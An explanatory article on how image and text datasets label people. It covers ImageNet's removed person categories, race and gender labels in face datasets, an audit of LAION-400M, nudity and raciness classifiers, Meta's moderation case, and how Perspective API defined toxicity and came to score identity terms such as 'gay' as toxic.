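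The team had added to the confusion by taking the pictures offline in January 2019 without explanation. Paglen told Barber (2019), in *The Viral App That Labels You Isn't Quite What You Think*, that he was surprised to see so much of a "historically important database" disappear. Chris Dulhanty, a graduate student who had asked the team for data and received no answer, assumed the website had technical problems.

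Crawford and Paglen also objected to deleting the images. They argued that people had already downloaded the pictures many times, so taking them offline would not stop anyone from using them, but would make it harder for researchers to trace a fault in a working system back to its training data. They left finding a harmless way to give researchers access to future work, and did not propose keeping everything in public view.

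### What the 2021 release still contains

Crawford later examined the repaired release of ImageNet with Sasha Luccioni, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face. They found that it still contained 25,593 pictures from the removed categories, about 2.5% of the pictures in those categories. Many pictures had belonged to more than one category, so when the ImageNet team deleted a category, some of its pictures stayed under another. Some of these changes were harmless, such as pictures from "songstress" remaining under "singer". But pictures from "cover girl" remained under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" under "bosom", so pictures of people now serve as examples of underwear or a body part.

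The surviving categories include "friend" and "stranger", which depend on a relationship that the photograph doesn't show. "Assistant professor" also survived, although Crawford and Paglen had singled it out in 2019 as a label that no photograph could support. "President" and "ex-president" are separate categories, though all the presidents pictured are now former US presidents. Labels like "friend" passed because the students had no reason to find them offensive and the crowdworkers could easily picture them.

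Luccioni and Crawford's most serious findings are about the pictures. The category "model" is almost entirely sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. "Sleeper" includes people asleep on trains and in parks, apparently unaware of the camera, and "birth" includes a close-up of a woman in labour. Thousands of people, including children, are identifiable, and nobody asked for their consent.

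The students judged words, and their instructions described unsafe categories in some detail. Luccioni and Crawford are therefore not quite right that the students judged images or that Yang and colleagues never defined "safe". But the real procedure was more limited than the one Luccioni and Crawford describe, because people could apply both filters, for safety and for ease of imagining, without looking at the pictures. "Sleeper" is a safe word and easy to imagine, so the category passed both filters, along with its photographs of sleeping strangers.

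The repair did not change the 1,000-category version, but the team later found 562,626 faces in it, spread over 17% of its pictures. They made a copy with the faces blurred, which protects people's privacy to some extent, and reported only a marginal loss of accuracy in recognising objects. The loss is small because most of these pictures are there to show something other than faces.

### Whether to label people at all

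Luccioni and Crawford do not think a third filter would solve the problem. They object to what they call automated essentialism, which treats a person's identity as something fixed and visible that a program can read from a picture. They ask why someone hanging up laundry should be labeled a "washerwoman", or a woman holding a child a "mother". In their view, the team used imageability to assign a number to something that is subjective or not visible at all. They hope future datasets will not assign categories to people.

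This argument is convincing for "stranger", "daughter" and "assistant professor", because the picture doesn't show the relevant facts, but it is less convincing for "skier". A photograph of someone going down a slope on skis is good evidence that they are skiing, and an annotator can say so without believing anything about their essence. The word does suggest a little more than the picture shows, since someone who skis only once is hardly a skier. Yang and colleagues raise a similar doubt about "basketball player" and wonder whether "person interacting with a basketball" would be better. A label for the activity would serve most practical purposes, including watching over swimmers, without claiming anything about what kind of person is in the picture.

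Having no labels for people also has a drawback, because imbalances in the pictures would remain but be harder to prove. The finding that only 6.2% of a typical category's pictures showed dark skin depended on someone annotating skin colour. Luccioni and Crawford themselves rely on similar judgments when they report that "rapper" contains only Black men and that "legal representative" contains only men in business suits.

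They do praise one dataset that labels people, Casual Conversations, whose participants agreed to take part, were paid and stated their own age and gender. So they object mainly to labels that strangers assign by looking, without permission. Self-description avoids guesswork, but it works only when the dataset's makers can ask the people in it, and ImageNet's creators took its pictures from the internet. Labels for activities would not solve the consent problem either, because a skier may object to being in the dataset even if the label is accurate.

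### Who uses the repaired version

Luccioni and Crawford also checked which version of ImageNet developers had used to train 65 models in timm, a popular library of image models. Only one used the repaired release. Another 24 used the official 2011 version, 32 used Google's own copy of it, and 6 used a Microsoft copy that still had the categories removed in the repair. The remaining 2 used ImageNet-21K-P, a version that leaves out categories with few pictures.

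Only 20 of the 65 models came after the repair, by Luccioni and Crawford's count, so 1 in 20 is a fairer figure than 1 in 65, though still very low. Large companies already had their own copies, and developers who want to compare a new model with an old one have a good reason to train both on the same data. The survey covers only models that developers had shared publicly, and Luccioni and Crawford could not tell how many commercial products used any version.

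Developers often train a model on ImageNet first and then adapt it to another task with a new list of categories, so a model trained on the old version will not necessarily call anyone a "loser". In *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni argues that associations from the old categories can affect the model even after the names have gone, but she does not measure how often this happens.

More recent evidence comes from download counts on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. In February 2025, the site's *All the ImageNets*, a list of copies that work with the timm software library, showed about 1,870 downloads of the original full release and about 1,840 of three copies based on the repaired one. In March 2026, the site showed about 4,930 downloads of the original, about 690 of the three repaired copies and about 95,000 of the 1,000-category version.

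Download counts are a rough guide because they vary a good deal, one person or script can download the same files many times, and people who download the files may not train a model on them. A copy of Hugging Face's *imagenet 22k wds* page, which hosts the original release, was also saved in March 2026 and showed 2,548 downloads for the previous month. Even that is more than three times the total for the repaired copies. Visitors can read on the page that a newer release has replaced this one and that some of the removed categories are offensive or sensitive, so people who choose the original have had some warning.

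Other developers use the repaired data for reasons unrelated to labels for people. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025), a paper on a faster design for image classifiers, reports experiments on a version with 10,450 categories, which it describes as a common variant that makes the benchmark more accessible. Hugging Face lists the 10,450-category version as derived from the repaired release. Someone else wrote new captions for the whole dataset and shared them on Hugging Face, noting that "for some reason" it had only about 19,000 categories instead of 21,000.

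## Labels for race, gender, attractiveness and nudity in other image datasets

ImageNet's team treated "woman" as a sensitive label for a photograph, but many face datasets deliberately include labels for sex and race, often so that researchers can check whether a program works equally well for everyone. People draw the lines between races by social convention, even though sex and race labels look more factual than "loser". Convention also determines which bare bodies count as indecent.

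### Race in face datasets

In *One Label, One Billion Faces*, Khan and Fu (2021) tested whether racial categories with the same name have the same meaning in different datasets. They used four face datasets from fairness research (BFW, FairFace, LAOFIW and RFW) that all have categories for Black, White, East Asian and South Asian people. In datasets like these, annotators usually assign a race by looking at the picture, without input from the person pictured.

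Khan and Fu trained one classifier on each dataset, using 80% of its faces. They reasoned that each classifier would learn the rules its dataset's annotators had followed, so they could compare the rules by running the classifiers on the same face. They tested each classifier on the remaining 20% of its own dataset and on the other three datasets.

| Training dataset | Faces | People | Accuracy on its own test faces | Average accuracy on the other datasets |
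|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFW | 20,000 | 800 | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| FairFace | 71,781 | 71,781 | 85.7% | 81.0% |
| LAOFIW | 9,906 | 9,906 | 80.9% | 76.5% |
| RFW | 40,573 | 11,400 | 93.0% | 80.8% |

The classifiers did better than random guessing among four categories, which would be right a quarter of the time, so the datasets have a lot in common, as Khan and Fu acknowledge. The classifier trained on BFW, which has pictures of only 800 people, had the biggest drop in accuracy on other datasets. This may be because it was trained on too few faces, rather than because BFW's annotators had an unusual idea of race.

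To find out which explanation was right, Khan and Fu divided each dataset into three parts and trained a classifier on each part. Except for LAOFIW, classifiers from the same dataset agreed with each other more than classifiers from different datasets did, although each was trained on only a third of the pictures. On FairFace's pictures, for example, the average agreement was 0.60 within datasets and 0.55 between them, where 1 again means complete agreement. Khan and Fu conclude that the datasets follow conflicting rules. This is plausible, but the difference is small, and classifiers from the same dataset may agree more because they were trained on similar faces from the same source.

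Agreement among the four main classifiers was highest for faces labelled Black, at 0.78, followed by East Asian at 0.73, South Asian at 0.645 and White at 0.615. BFW and RFW contain several photographs of each person, and the disagreements clustered on certain people, so an unlucky angle or bad lighting cannot explain most of them.

Khan and Fu suspect that the high agreement reflects a narrow range of Black faces in the datasets rather than quality. They collected pictures of eight ethnic groups by hand, two from each region. The classifiers agreed almost perfectly about Koreans (0.96) and Icelanders (0.94), and nearly as well about Gambians (0.89). Agreement was much lower for Ethiopians (0.58), Sardinians (0.49), Filipinos (0.47) and the Baloch, a people of western South Asia (0.35). Most African Americans have ancestors from West or Central Africa, so a dataset made largely from American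 pictures may include few people who look Ethiopian.

Each group had only 27 to 49 pictures, so the exact figures are not reliable, but the gap between Gambians and Ethiopians is too wide to ignore. A dataset can therefore have equal numbers of people in every racial category and still leave out those who do not fit the stereotype. Adding Ethiopian faces would help, just as adding beekeepers in ordinary clothes would help with "beekeeper". But annotators would still not know how to label people of mixed ancestry, or people from the Middle East or North Africa, who have no obvious place among the four categories. Khan and Fu also point out that someone who is Black in the United States may not be Black in Brazil, so annotators in the two countries could each follow their local convention correctly and label the same person differently.

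### Gender and attractiveness

Ziwei Liu and colleagues at the Chinese University of Hong Kong released CelebA in 2015. It has more than 200,000 pictures of celebrities, each with 40 yes-or-no labels. One label is "male", and a "no" means female. Others are "young" and "attractive".

"Attractive" is a value-laden category even though it is a compliment. An annotator who answers "no" is recording a personal taste, or a guess about other people's, and the yes-or-no format hides how much tastes differ. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, explain how a flattering label can do harm. If a program tags fewer pictures of one social group than of others as "beautiful", it presents that group as less worthy of esteem, even though no individual is insulted.

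Ideas about attractiveness also affect programs that weren't designed to judge it. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 26,400 faces with two versions of Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. They asked for people of different races and genders with traits such as attractive or unattractive, intelligent or unintelligent, and trustworthy or untrustworthy, then used other software to measure how similar the faces were. Faces made for "intelligent" or "trustworthy" people were closer to the "attractive" faces, and those made for "unintelligent" or "untrustworthy" people were closer to the "unattractive" ones. When the researchers mentioned no trait, the newer version's women were closer to "attractive" and its men closer to "unattractive" by at least one of the two measures of similarity.

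Doh and colleagues also ran the faces through three gender classifiers, which made more mistakes with women than with men, particularly with women generated from negative descriptions. The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the gender they had asked the image generator for. The people pictured do not exist and have no gender, so the mistakes show a mismatch between the faces the generator produces for women and the faces the classifiers label as women.

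In 2020 Google changed Cloud Vision, its image-tagging service for developers, to return "person" instead of "man" or "woman". *Computer Vision and Conflicting Values* (Hanley, Barocas and colleagues, 2021) quotes Google's explanation that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance". Amazon's rival service, Rekognition, was still predicting "male" or "female" in April 2021.

Google's explanation is too strong as a claim about most people, because their appearance is good evidence of their gender. It is right about some people, but a program can't identify them. The errors mainly affect transgender and non-binary people, and both available answers are wrong for a non-binary person.

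### Describing people to blind users

Leaving out such labels disadvantages people who cannot see the picture. Blind people use software that reads web pages aloud, including any description attached to an image. Few people who post photographs write one, so in 2016 Facebook began generating descriptions automatically.

Hanley and colleagues used Facebook's public statements to reconstruct its policy for a program that describes photographs. Annotators named the most prominent things in each of a sample of photographs. Facebook took the 200 most common answers and removed 103, including words for gender and vague adjectives such as "young". It kept "baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry". The program mentioned something only if it was at least about 80% confident, or as much as 98% for a few sensitive concepts. The descriptions were often too sparse to be useful. For example, the program described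 a photograph of President Kennedy in his car moments before his assassination as "Ten people, car."

Museums that write descriptions by hand have made other choices. The guidelines of the Cooper Hewitt design museum in New York start from the principle that blind visitors should get whatever sighted visitors can see. They recommend describing skin tone, and they allow words for gender where it is "clearly performed and/or verifiable". A museum can apply this rule because its staff know the works and can look up the people in them, which Facebook could not do for the about 350 million pictures it was receiving a day.

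A possible compromise is to describe visible details, such as long hair, instead of saying "woman", and let listeners draw their own conclusions. In an earlier study that Hanley and colleagues cite, 24 of 25 screen-reader users preferred this. It respects the person in the picture and gives blind users some of the evidence that sighted people have. But a sighted person judges gender from dozens of small clues, while a listener who hears only "person" and "red nail polish" may rely too heavily on the polish. Somebody also has to decide which details to mention, even when a program can recognise them with near certainty. Omitting a wheelchair from the description of a protest for disabled people's rights would leave out something central, but mentioning it in a picture of a birthday party might draw attention to something irrelevant.

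### Why audits need labels that critics reject

Katzman and colleagues describe a conflict between harms that applies well beyond descriptions for blind people. Tags for social groups can make the boundaries between groups seem natural and fixed, but removing the tags, which is the simplest remedy, can hide the groups. A program without such tags might label a picture of women marching for the vote "people", "walking" and "street".

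Auditors cannot prove that a program treats a group badly without labels for traits such as race and gender. To get those labels, they have to sort strangers by race and gender, which is what critics object to. ImageNet's team faced this difficulty when it collected labels for gender and skin colour and then withheld them. Auditors' findings may also not apply to other datasets, since Khan and Fu's results suggest that "Asian" covers different faces in different datasets.

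Dataset creators can rarely ask the people in internet pictures to describe themselves. Some datasets record skin tone instead of race. Skin tone is easier to see, but it leaves out other features that affect how people classify a face.

The dilemma is less severe once auditors say what a label is supposed to measure. A race or gender assigned by a stranger is weak evidence of who somebody is, but people often discriminate based on what they see, without asking how anyone identifies. Khan and Fu cite Hanna and colleagues' argument that racial categories matter because other people's beliefs about a person's race affect that person's life. Perceived race is the right thing to measure in an audit of whether a program treats people who look Black worse, and a label based on looks can be valid for that purpose. There is still a risk that the labels will be used for purposes the auditors never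 intended.

### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent attempt at such an audit. LAION-400M contains 400 million pictures from the web with the text that accompanied them, and developers use it to train programs that connect images with language. The paper labelled the people in these pictures by perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity.

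There were too many pictures to label by hand, so the researchers used software to find the people in them. After discarding those who appeared too small to judge, they had 199,931,986 people in about 107.5 million pictures. For gender, they had three AI models that can interpret images label a sample of three million people as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They selected 100,000 of these examples, almost all of which had received the same label from all three models, and used them to train a classifier that labeled everyone else. For race or ethnicity, they used seven categories and an "unclear" option. They first searched the captions for words connected with each category, such as the names of countries, and then kept only examples on which the three models agreed.

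The gender classifier was right on 97.2% of its test examples, and the race or ethnicity classifier on 87.4%. These figures overstate the classifiers' accuracy, because the test examples came from the same selected set, from which most doubtful cases had already been removed. A check by two people on 648 other pictures is more informative. For race and ethnicity, their agreement with the classifier averaged 0.638, and their agreement with each other was only 0.654. The classifier therefore agreed with a human annotator about as well as a second human did, so the low agreement reflects the categories as much as the software.

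About 42% of the figures were men and 35% women. White people made up about 28%, roughly four times the share of Black people, the next largest group, and the classifier marked the race of more than half of all figures "unclear". The researchers then searched the captions for 63 words related to crime, such as "thief", "suspect" and "terrorist", and compared the people in those pictures with the people in the whole collection. Men's share was 57% higher than expected, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times the expected share. White and East Asian people's shares were each 22% lower.

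A caption containing "arrest" or "prosecution" may accompany a picture of a police officer, a lawyer or a victim, so these figures do not mean that the captions call the people criminals. Part of the association might also come from the labelling. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their gender classifier sometimes relied on clothing when most of the person was hidden. If the other classifier likewise relied on deserts or uniforms to label people "Middle Eastern", it would apply that label more often in pictures of armed conflict. This probably would not explain a threefold increase by itself, but nobody has measured how much it contributes.

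The researchers also used the labels to compare the collection with models trained on it or on similar data. How often a word appeared with pictures of men or of women accounted for 60–70% of the variation in how strongly the models linked that word with either gender. The researchers could not conclude anything about race, because too few words appeared often enough with people who were not White.

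Girrbach and colleagues acknowledge that their labels record only how people look and have no category for non-binary people. They warn that automatic labelling at this scale could turn current prejudices into "a seemingly objective ground truth" for later systems. They share the labels only with researchers who request them and accept conditions that rule out surveillance and commercial profiling. This is a sensible precaution, but it depends on researchers following the conditions.

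### What European law bans

The European Union's AI Act treats labelling a dataset differently from classifying a particular person. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that use biometric data, such as measurements of a face, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The ban does not cover the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, and there is a further exception for law enforcement. An auditor in Europe may therefore label faces by perceived race to test a program, but a shop may not use a camera to guess its customers' race. The labelling exception does not specify when strangers' photographs collected from the web count as lawfully acquired.

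The list does not include sex, age or attractiveness, so this ban does not stop a company from selling a program that guesses whether someone is a man or a woman. A separate ban, in force since the same date, covers systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Emotion recognition elsewhere remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, along with some biometric categorisation that the first ban does not cover.

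An amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it added a ban on apps that use AI to undress people in pictures and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and biometric categorisation. Neither change affects the two bans of February 2025.

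### Nudity and "raciness"

Programs that detect indecent pictures have to turn a social rule about bodies into something measurable. Early ones counted skin-coloured pixels and flagged a picture if there were too many. This method could mistake pictures of people in bikinis for pornography, especially people with larger bodies, according to *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024). Newer classifiers instead learn from labelled examples, and so adopt whatever rule was used to label those examples.

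Some commercial services also rate how "racy", or sexually suggestive, a picture is. For the Guardian's *There Is No Standard* (2023), two journalists ran hundreds of photographs through services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon. One picture, released by the US National Cancer Institute, showed how to do a breast examination. Google gave it the highest score for raciness, Microsoft was 82% confident that it was sexually explicit, and Amazon labelled it "explicit nudity". Microsoft's service also gave a photograph of women in underwear a raciness score of 96%, and one of men in underwear 14%.

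One of the journalists, Gianluca Mauro, then tested Microsoft's service on himself. He scored below 22% when he was bare-chested and in long trousers. The score rose to 97% when he put on a bra, even though it covered more of him, and was 99% when the bra was next to him. The service had apparently learned to associate a common piece of women's clothing with sex, and was clearly not measuring how much of a body was visible here.

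The journalists chose the photographs, so their investigation is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told them that the company's initial results did not suggest more false positives for women than for men. Mauro also posted the two underwear pictures on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. The picture of women got 8 views in an hour and the picture of men got 655, but one pair of posts cannot establish that a raciness score caused the difference. Nobody outside the companies knew who had labelled the training pictures, so Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, was guessing when she told The Guardian that the labellers were probably straight men.

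A larger test supports the journalists' main finding. In *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024) tested three classifiers that detect "not safe for work" (NSFW) pictures. Developers use such classifiers to check the output of image generators and to filter training pictures, and NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier* documentation offers one for the latter purpose. Leu and colleagues ran the three classifiers on more than 22,000 ordinary photographs from two datasets already labeled for perceived gender. They treated all the photographs as harmless, so they counted every flag as a false positive.

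All three classifiers flagged women more often than men. The widest gap was 17.9 percentage points, for a classifier that had wrongly flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Many of the flagged women were playing sport, eating or posing for the camera. Few men were flagged, and many of those looked feminine or did not conform to expectations of their gender. The classifiers also flagged lighter-skinned and younger people more often. Some of the gap between women and men may come from differences in the photographs, since it was much smaller in the dataset with more strictly chosen pictures. The audit could not measure how much real pornography each classifier missed, and it depended on gender labels that strangers had assigned based on people's appearance.

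### Nudes in art

Riccio and colleagues quote the Oxford dictionary's definition of pornography, which depends on whether the maker intended to arouse "erotic rather than aesthetic feelings". Viewers cannot always tell the maker's intention from the picture, and some artists deliberately blur the difference. Riccio and colleagues tested three other classifiers on 143 contemporary works that social media platforms had censored, on nudes from the online collection WikiArt, and on pictures from pornographic Reddit forums. The table gives the share of pictures that each classifier flagged as unsafe.

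| Pictures | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 censored artworks | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector, which the dating app Bumble developed, flagged the least art but let through more than a quarter of the pornography. It flagged nudity less often in general and was no better at recognising art. Two of the three classifiers flagged WikiArt's female nudes more often than its male ones, by about three percentage points, and the third flagged both at nearly the same rate.

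The researchers call every flagged artwork a false positive because they assume that platforms should allow all artistic nudity. They acknowledge that any line between art and pornography is a simplification. A platform that bans explicit photographs regardless of artistic merit would count some of these flags as correct, so a nudity classifier's false positive rate depends on policy as well as software.

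Riccio and colleagues then trained the classifiers further, using WikiArt nudes as examples of safe pictures and the Reddit pictures as unsafe ones. All three became more than 95% accurate on new pictures from those two sources. But they accepted only about 60% of the censored works, and Private Detector did much worse than before. Two thirds of these works were photographs or looked like photographs, so the classifiers may have learned to tell paintings from photographs more than art from pornography. The researchers had more success with a model that compared each picture with phrases such as "Fine Art Nudity" and "Obscene Nudity". It accepted 84.7% of the censored works but caught only 82.8% of the pornography, and most of the pictures it missed showed women in elegant poses and lighting.

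### Meta's rule about chests

Meta allowed pictures of men's nipples on Instagram but required women's to be covered, with some exceptions. To apply this rule, a moderator has to decide whether a bare chest belongs to a woman. A nudity label therefore also includes a judgment about gender, and a classifier trained on moderators' decisions would learn both judgments together.

Meta wrongly took down two posts by a couple in the United States who identify as transgender and non-binary. The pictures, posted in 2021 and 2022, showed the couple with bare chests and covered nipples. Tavares (2023), in *Meta’s Oversight Board publishes decision on cases of gender identity and nudity*, writes that the captions discussed transgender health care and raised money for one partner's breast-removal surgery. *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (Global Freedom of Expression, 2024) lists the case under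 Meta's rules on both sexual solicitation and nudity.

Meta later admitted that both removals were mistakes. The Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta pays to review its decisions, overturned them on 17 January 2023. It also criticized Meta's policies, which it said disproportionately affected women and LGBTQI+ users, and asked for clear criteria that would not discriminate by sex or gender identity. More careful moderators might have left these two posts up, since the nipples were covered. But they would still have had to decide whose chests the rule applied to, and the rule doesn't specify whether it applies to non-binary people.

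The Board recommended that Meta first carry out a comprehensive human rights assessment, consulting people from different cultures and with different political views. It did not tell Meta to allow or forbid all bare chests. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post Containing A Photo*, Meta committed only to "focused internal human rights due diligence" on its nudity policy.

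## How "toxicity" was defined and what classifiers learned from it

Platforms that moderate comments also have to turn a social rule about manners into something a program can measure. The best-known attempt is the Perspective API, which Google and its subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Google's *When computers learn to swear* explained at the time that many news sites had closed their comment sections because finding the abusive comments among millions took too much money and labour. A site could send Perspective a comment and get back a score between 0 and 1 for how toxic it was.

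Perspective API was free and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) found 241 research papers that used or studied it, including many that relied on it to build or grade language models. The paper argues that the API was never fit for such a central role, partly because of how Jigsaw defined toxicity.

### Rude, or likely to drive people away

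Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is both "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". But Hartmann and colleagues point out that the annotation scheme required only one of these conditions.

A regular on a football forum might greet an old friend with "you absolute muppet", which is rude but unlikely to make anyone leave. Another user might politely describe an operation in such detail that readers close the page. Neither comment is toxic by the public definition, yet an annotator who followed the scheme could label both toxic. The classifier therefore learned a broader category than the one Jigsaw described to its users. Hartmann and colleagues do not estimate how many labels this changed, but the share may not be large, since comments that drive people away are often rude as well.

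The public wording also varied. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, 2017) used "make you leave" instead of "make someone leave". The "someone" version is much easier to satisfy, because annotators have to predict a stranger's reaction rather than report their own, and almost any comment on a divisive subject might drive someone away.

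Hartmann and colleagues also object that toxic comments often hold people's attention. They cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media platforms after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. They also cite a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to attract more replies and longer reply chains than other conversations. *Liberals and conservatives share information differently on social media*, a study of tweets by members of the US Congress about the two parties, likewise found that more toxic tweets generally got more retweets, though liberals retweeted them much more than conservatives did.

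Insults may still drive some people away. Total time spent on a site can rise even if the person insulted leaves, and retweets by an author's supporters don't show how the target reacted. But the evidence undermines the idea that a comment affects everyone the same way. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw treated an effect that depends on the reader as a property of the text.

Defining toxicity by whether a comment makes people leave a discussion can also miss harm, because people who are used to insults may stay in a discussion that hurts them. *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance* (Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues, 2022) makes this point and adds that such a definition serves companies that want to keep users engaged, and may not protect the users themselves. All four authors worked for Google Research or DeepMind, so this criticism came from within Google's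 group of companies.

Perspective also gave scores for related attributes, such as insult, threat, profanity and "identity attack". Jigsaw defined each in a single sentence and did not explain how they were related. Many researchers ignored the distinctions and used the toxicity score to measure hate speech or political incivility. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets from Congress that people had coded for incivility, in which Perspective's best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33. F1 combines the share of flagged tweets that were uncivil with the share of uncivil tweets that were flagged, and a perfect classifier scores 1. The result shows that toxicity is a poor substitute for incivility, not that Perspective measured toxicity badly.

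### What a score of 0.8 means

Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a guide to a comment system for news sites, gives 0.8 as the default toxicity threshold. The score reflects how likely people are to call a comment toxic, not how severe the comment is. A mild insult could therefore score higher than a veiled threat if nearly everyone would call the insult toxic but people would disagree about the threat.

According to Perspective's documentation, which a user quoted on GitHub, a score of 0.8 for the comment "You are an idiot" indicates that 8 out of 10 people would perceive it as toxic. Jigsaw expected developers to use the fractional labels in Civil Comments the same way, according to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*. An early description by Conversation AI, the research project behind Perspective, made the more modest claim that the score reflected how similar a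 comment was to comments that people had called toxic.

Even the 8-out-of-10 reading does not specify which people to ask. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

Hartmann and colleagues reject the 8-out-of-10 reading. According to its technical documentation, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, and few real discussions are that hostile. Suppose the scores were perfectly accurate on such a dataset, so that four out of five comments scoring about 0.8 were toxic. A toxic comment would be four times as likely as a harmless one to get this score. Now take a site with 100 toxic comments and 900 harmless ones. If 4% of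 the toxic comments and 1% of the harmless ones score about 0.8, that is 4 toxic comments and 9 harmless ones, so only 31% of the comments with this score are toxic.

Equal scores also don't mean the same thing in every language. *Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2023) found that a platform using Perspective would moderate four times as many tweets, on average, if it scored them in German rather than in English translation. Hartmann and colleagues cite an abusive Hindi word that scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

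The same text could get a different score later because Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions or listing the changes. When other researchers rescored a well-known collection of text prompts, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had good reasons to update the model, since slurs and coded language change, but anyone comparing scores from 2019 and 2023 could mistake a change in the model for a change in how people talk. Perspective also scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation did not mention.

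### Words without a speaker

Perspective, like most classifiers of the time, scored each text without information about who wrote it, to whom, or in reply to what. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with the message "don't tell your mum about our chats". The message is harmless if a child's older sibling sends it while planning a surprise present, but it may be part of an attempt at sexual abuse if an unknown adult sends it to a 13-year-old. A classifier that receives only the text has to give both messages the same score.

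A paper that Jigsaw lists among its research found that context can make a post seem more or less toxic, and that annotators who do not see the context give a significant number of posts the opposite label. Surprisingly, context did not seem to make classifiers more accurate. For one of its datasets, Jigsaw showed annotators the previous comment, but that often does not reveal who is speaking or how the people know each other, so the football fan's friend would still look like the target of an insult.

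### Why "I am a gay man" scored as toxic

Early versions of Jigsaw's classifier gave high toxicity scores to sentences such as "I am a gay man". Dixon and colleagues traced the problem to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that annotators had labelled as toxic or not. Some words for groups of people appeared much more often in the toxic comments than in the dataset overall.

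| Word | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

Dixon and colleagues' percentages show how a classifier can come to associate the word "gay" with toxicity. In a sample of 10,000 comments with the same proportion of toxic comments as their test set (9.6%), 960 would be toxic. "Gay" would appear in about 29 of those (3% of 960) and in 50 comments altogether (0.5% of 10,000), so only 21 harmless comments would contain it. About 58% of the comments with the word would therefore be toxic, and a program with no other information about them would be right more often if it labeled them toxic than if it labeled them harmless.

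The other words in "I am a gay man" are too common to be strong signs of toxicity or harmlessness, so "gay" has a large effect on the score. Dixon and colleagues used neural networks, which can learn that a word means different things in different sentences, but they need examples to do so, and 21 harmless comments are very few. The sentence's short length raised the score further, because toxic comments tended to be short.

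The classifier would have learned the association even if every label in this dataset had been correct. As with the beekeepers in white suits, the remedy was more varied examples. Dixon and colleagues added 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the affected words, choosing enough passages of each length to bring the share of toxic examples for each word down to the average. They assumed that the articles were not toxic, and annotators confirmed this for 99.5% of a sample of 1,000. In the small count, adding 250 harmless comments with "gay" would make 29 out of 300 toxic, or just under 10%, so the word would no longer distinguish toxic comments from harmless ones.

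To test the remedy, the researchers wrote sentence templates and filled them with 51 words for groups of people. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" was harmless whatever the word, and "I hate all ___" was toxic. The templates produced 77,000 examples, half of them toxic. A classifier that treated the words alike would have the same false positive rate for each one. The researchers took the difference between each word's false positive rate and the overall rate, ignored whether it was positive or negative, and added up the differences:

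Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|

FPR is the overall false positive rate and FPRₜ is the rate for the word *t*. They did the same for false negatives, which are toxic examples the classifier missed. They also trained a control classifier with 4,620 randomly chosen passages from Wikipedia articles, to check whether extra data alone explained any improvement.

| Measure | Original | Random passages added | Balanced passages added |
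|---|---|---|---|
| Total difference in false positive rates | 74.13 | 77.72 | 52.94 |
| Total difference in false negative rates | 36.73 | 36.91 | 30.73 |
| AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments | 0.960 | 0.957 | 0.959 |
| AUC on the templates | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.960 |

AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen toxic comment a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. The balanced passages reduced the differences in false positive rates by 29%, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary comments. However, the method works only for words that somebody has thought to list. Short template sentences are also much simpler than real comments. In 2019 Borkan and colleagues added a large test set of real comments in which annotators had marked any groups mentioned.

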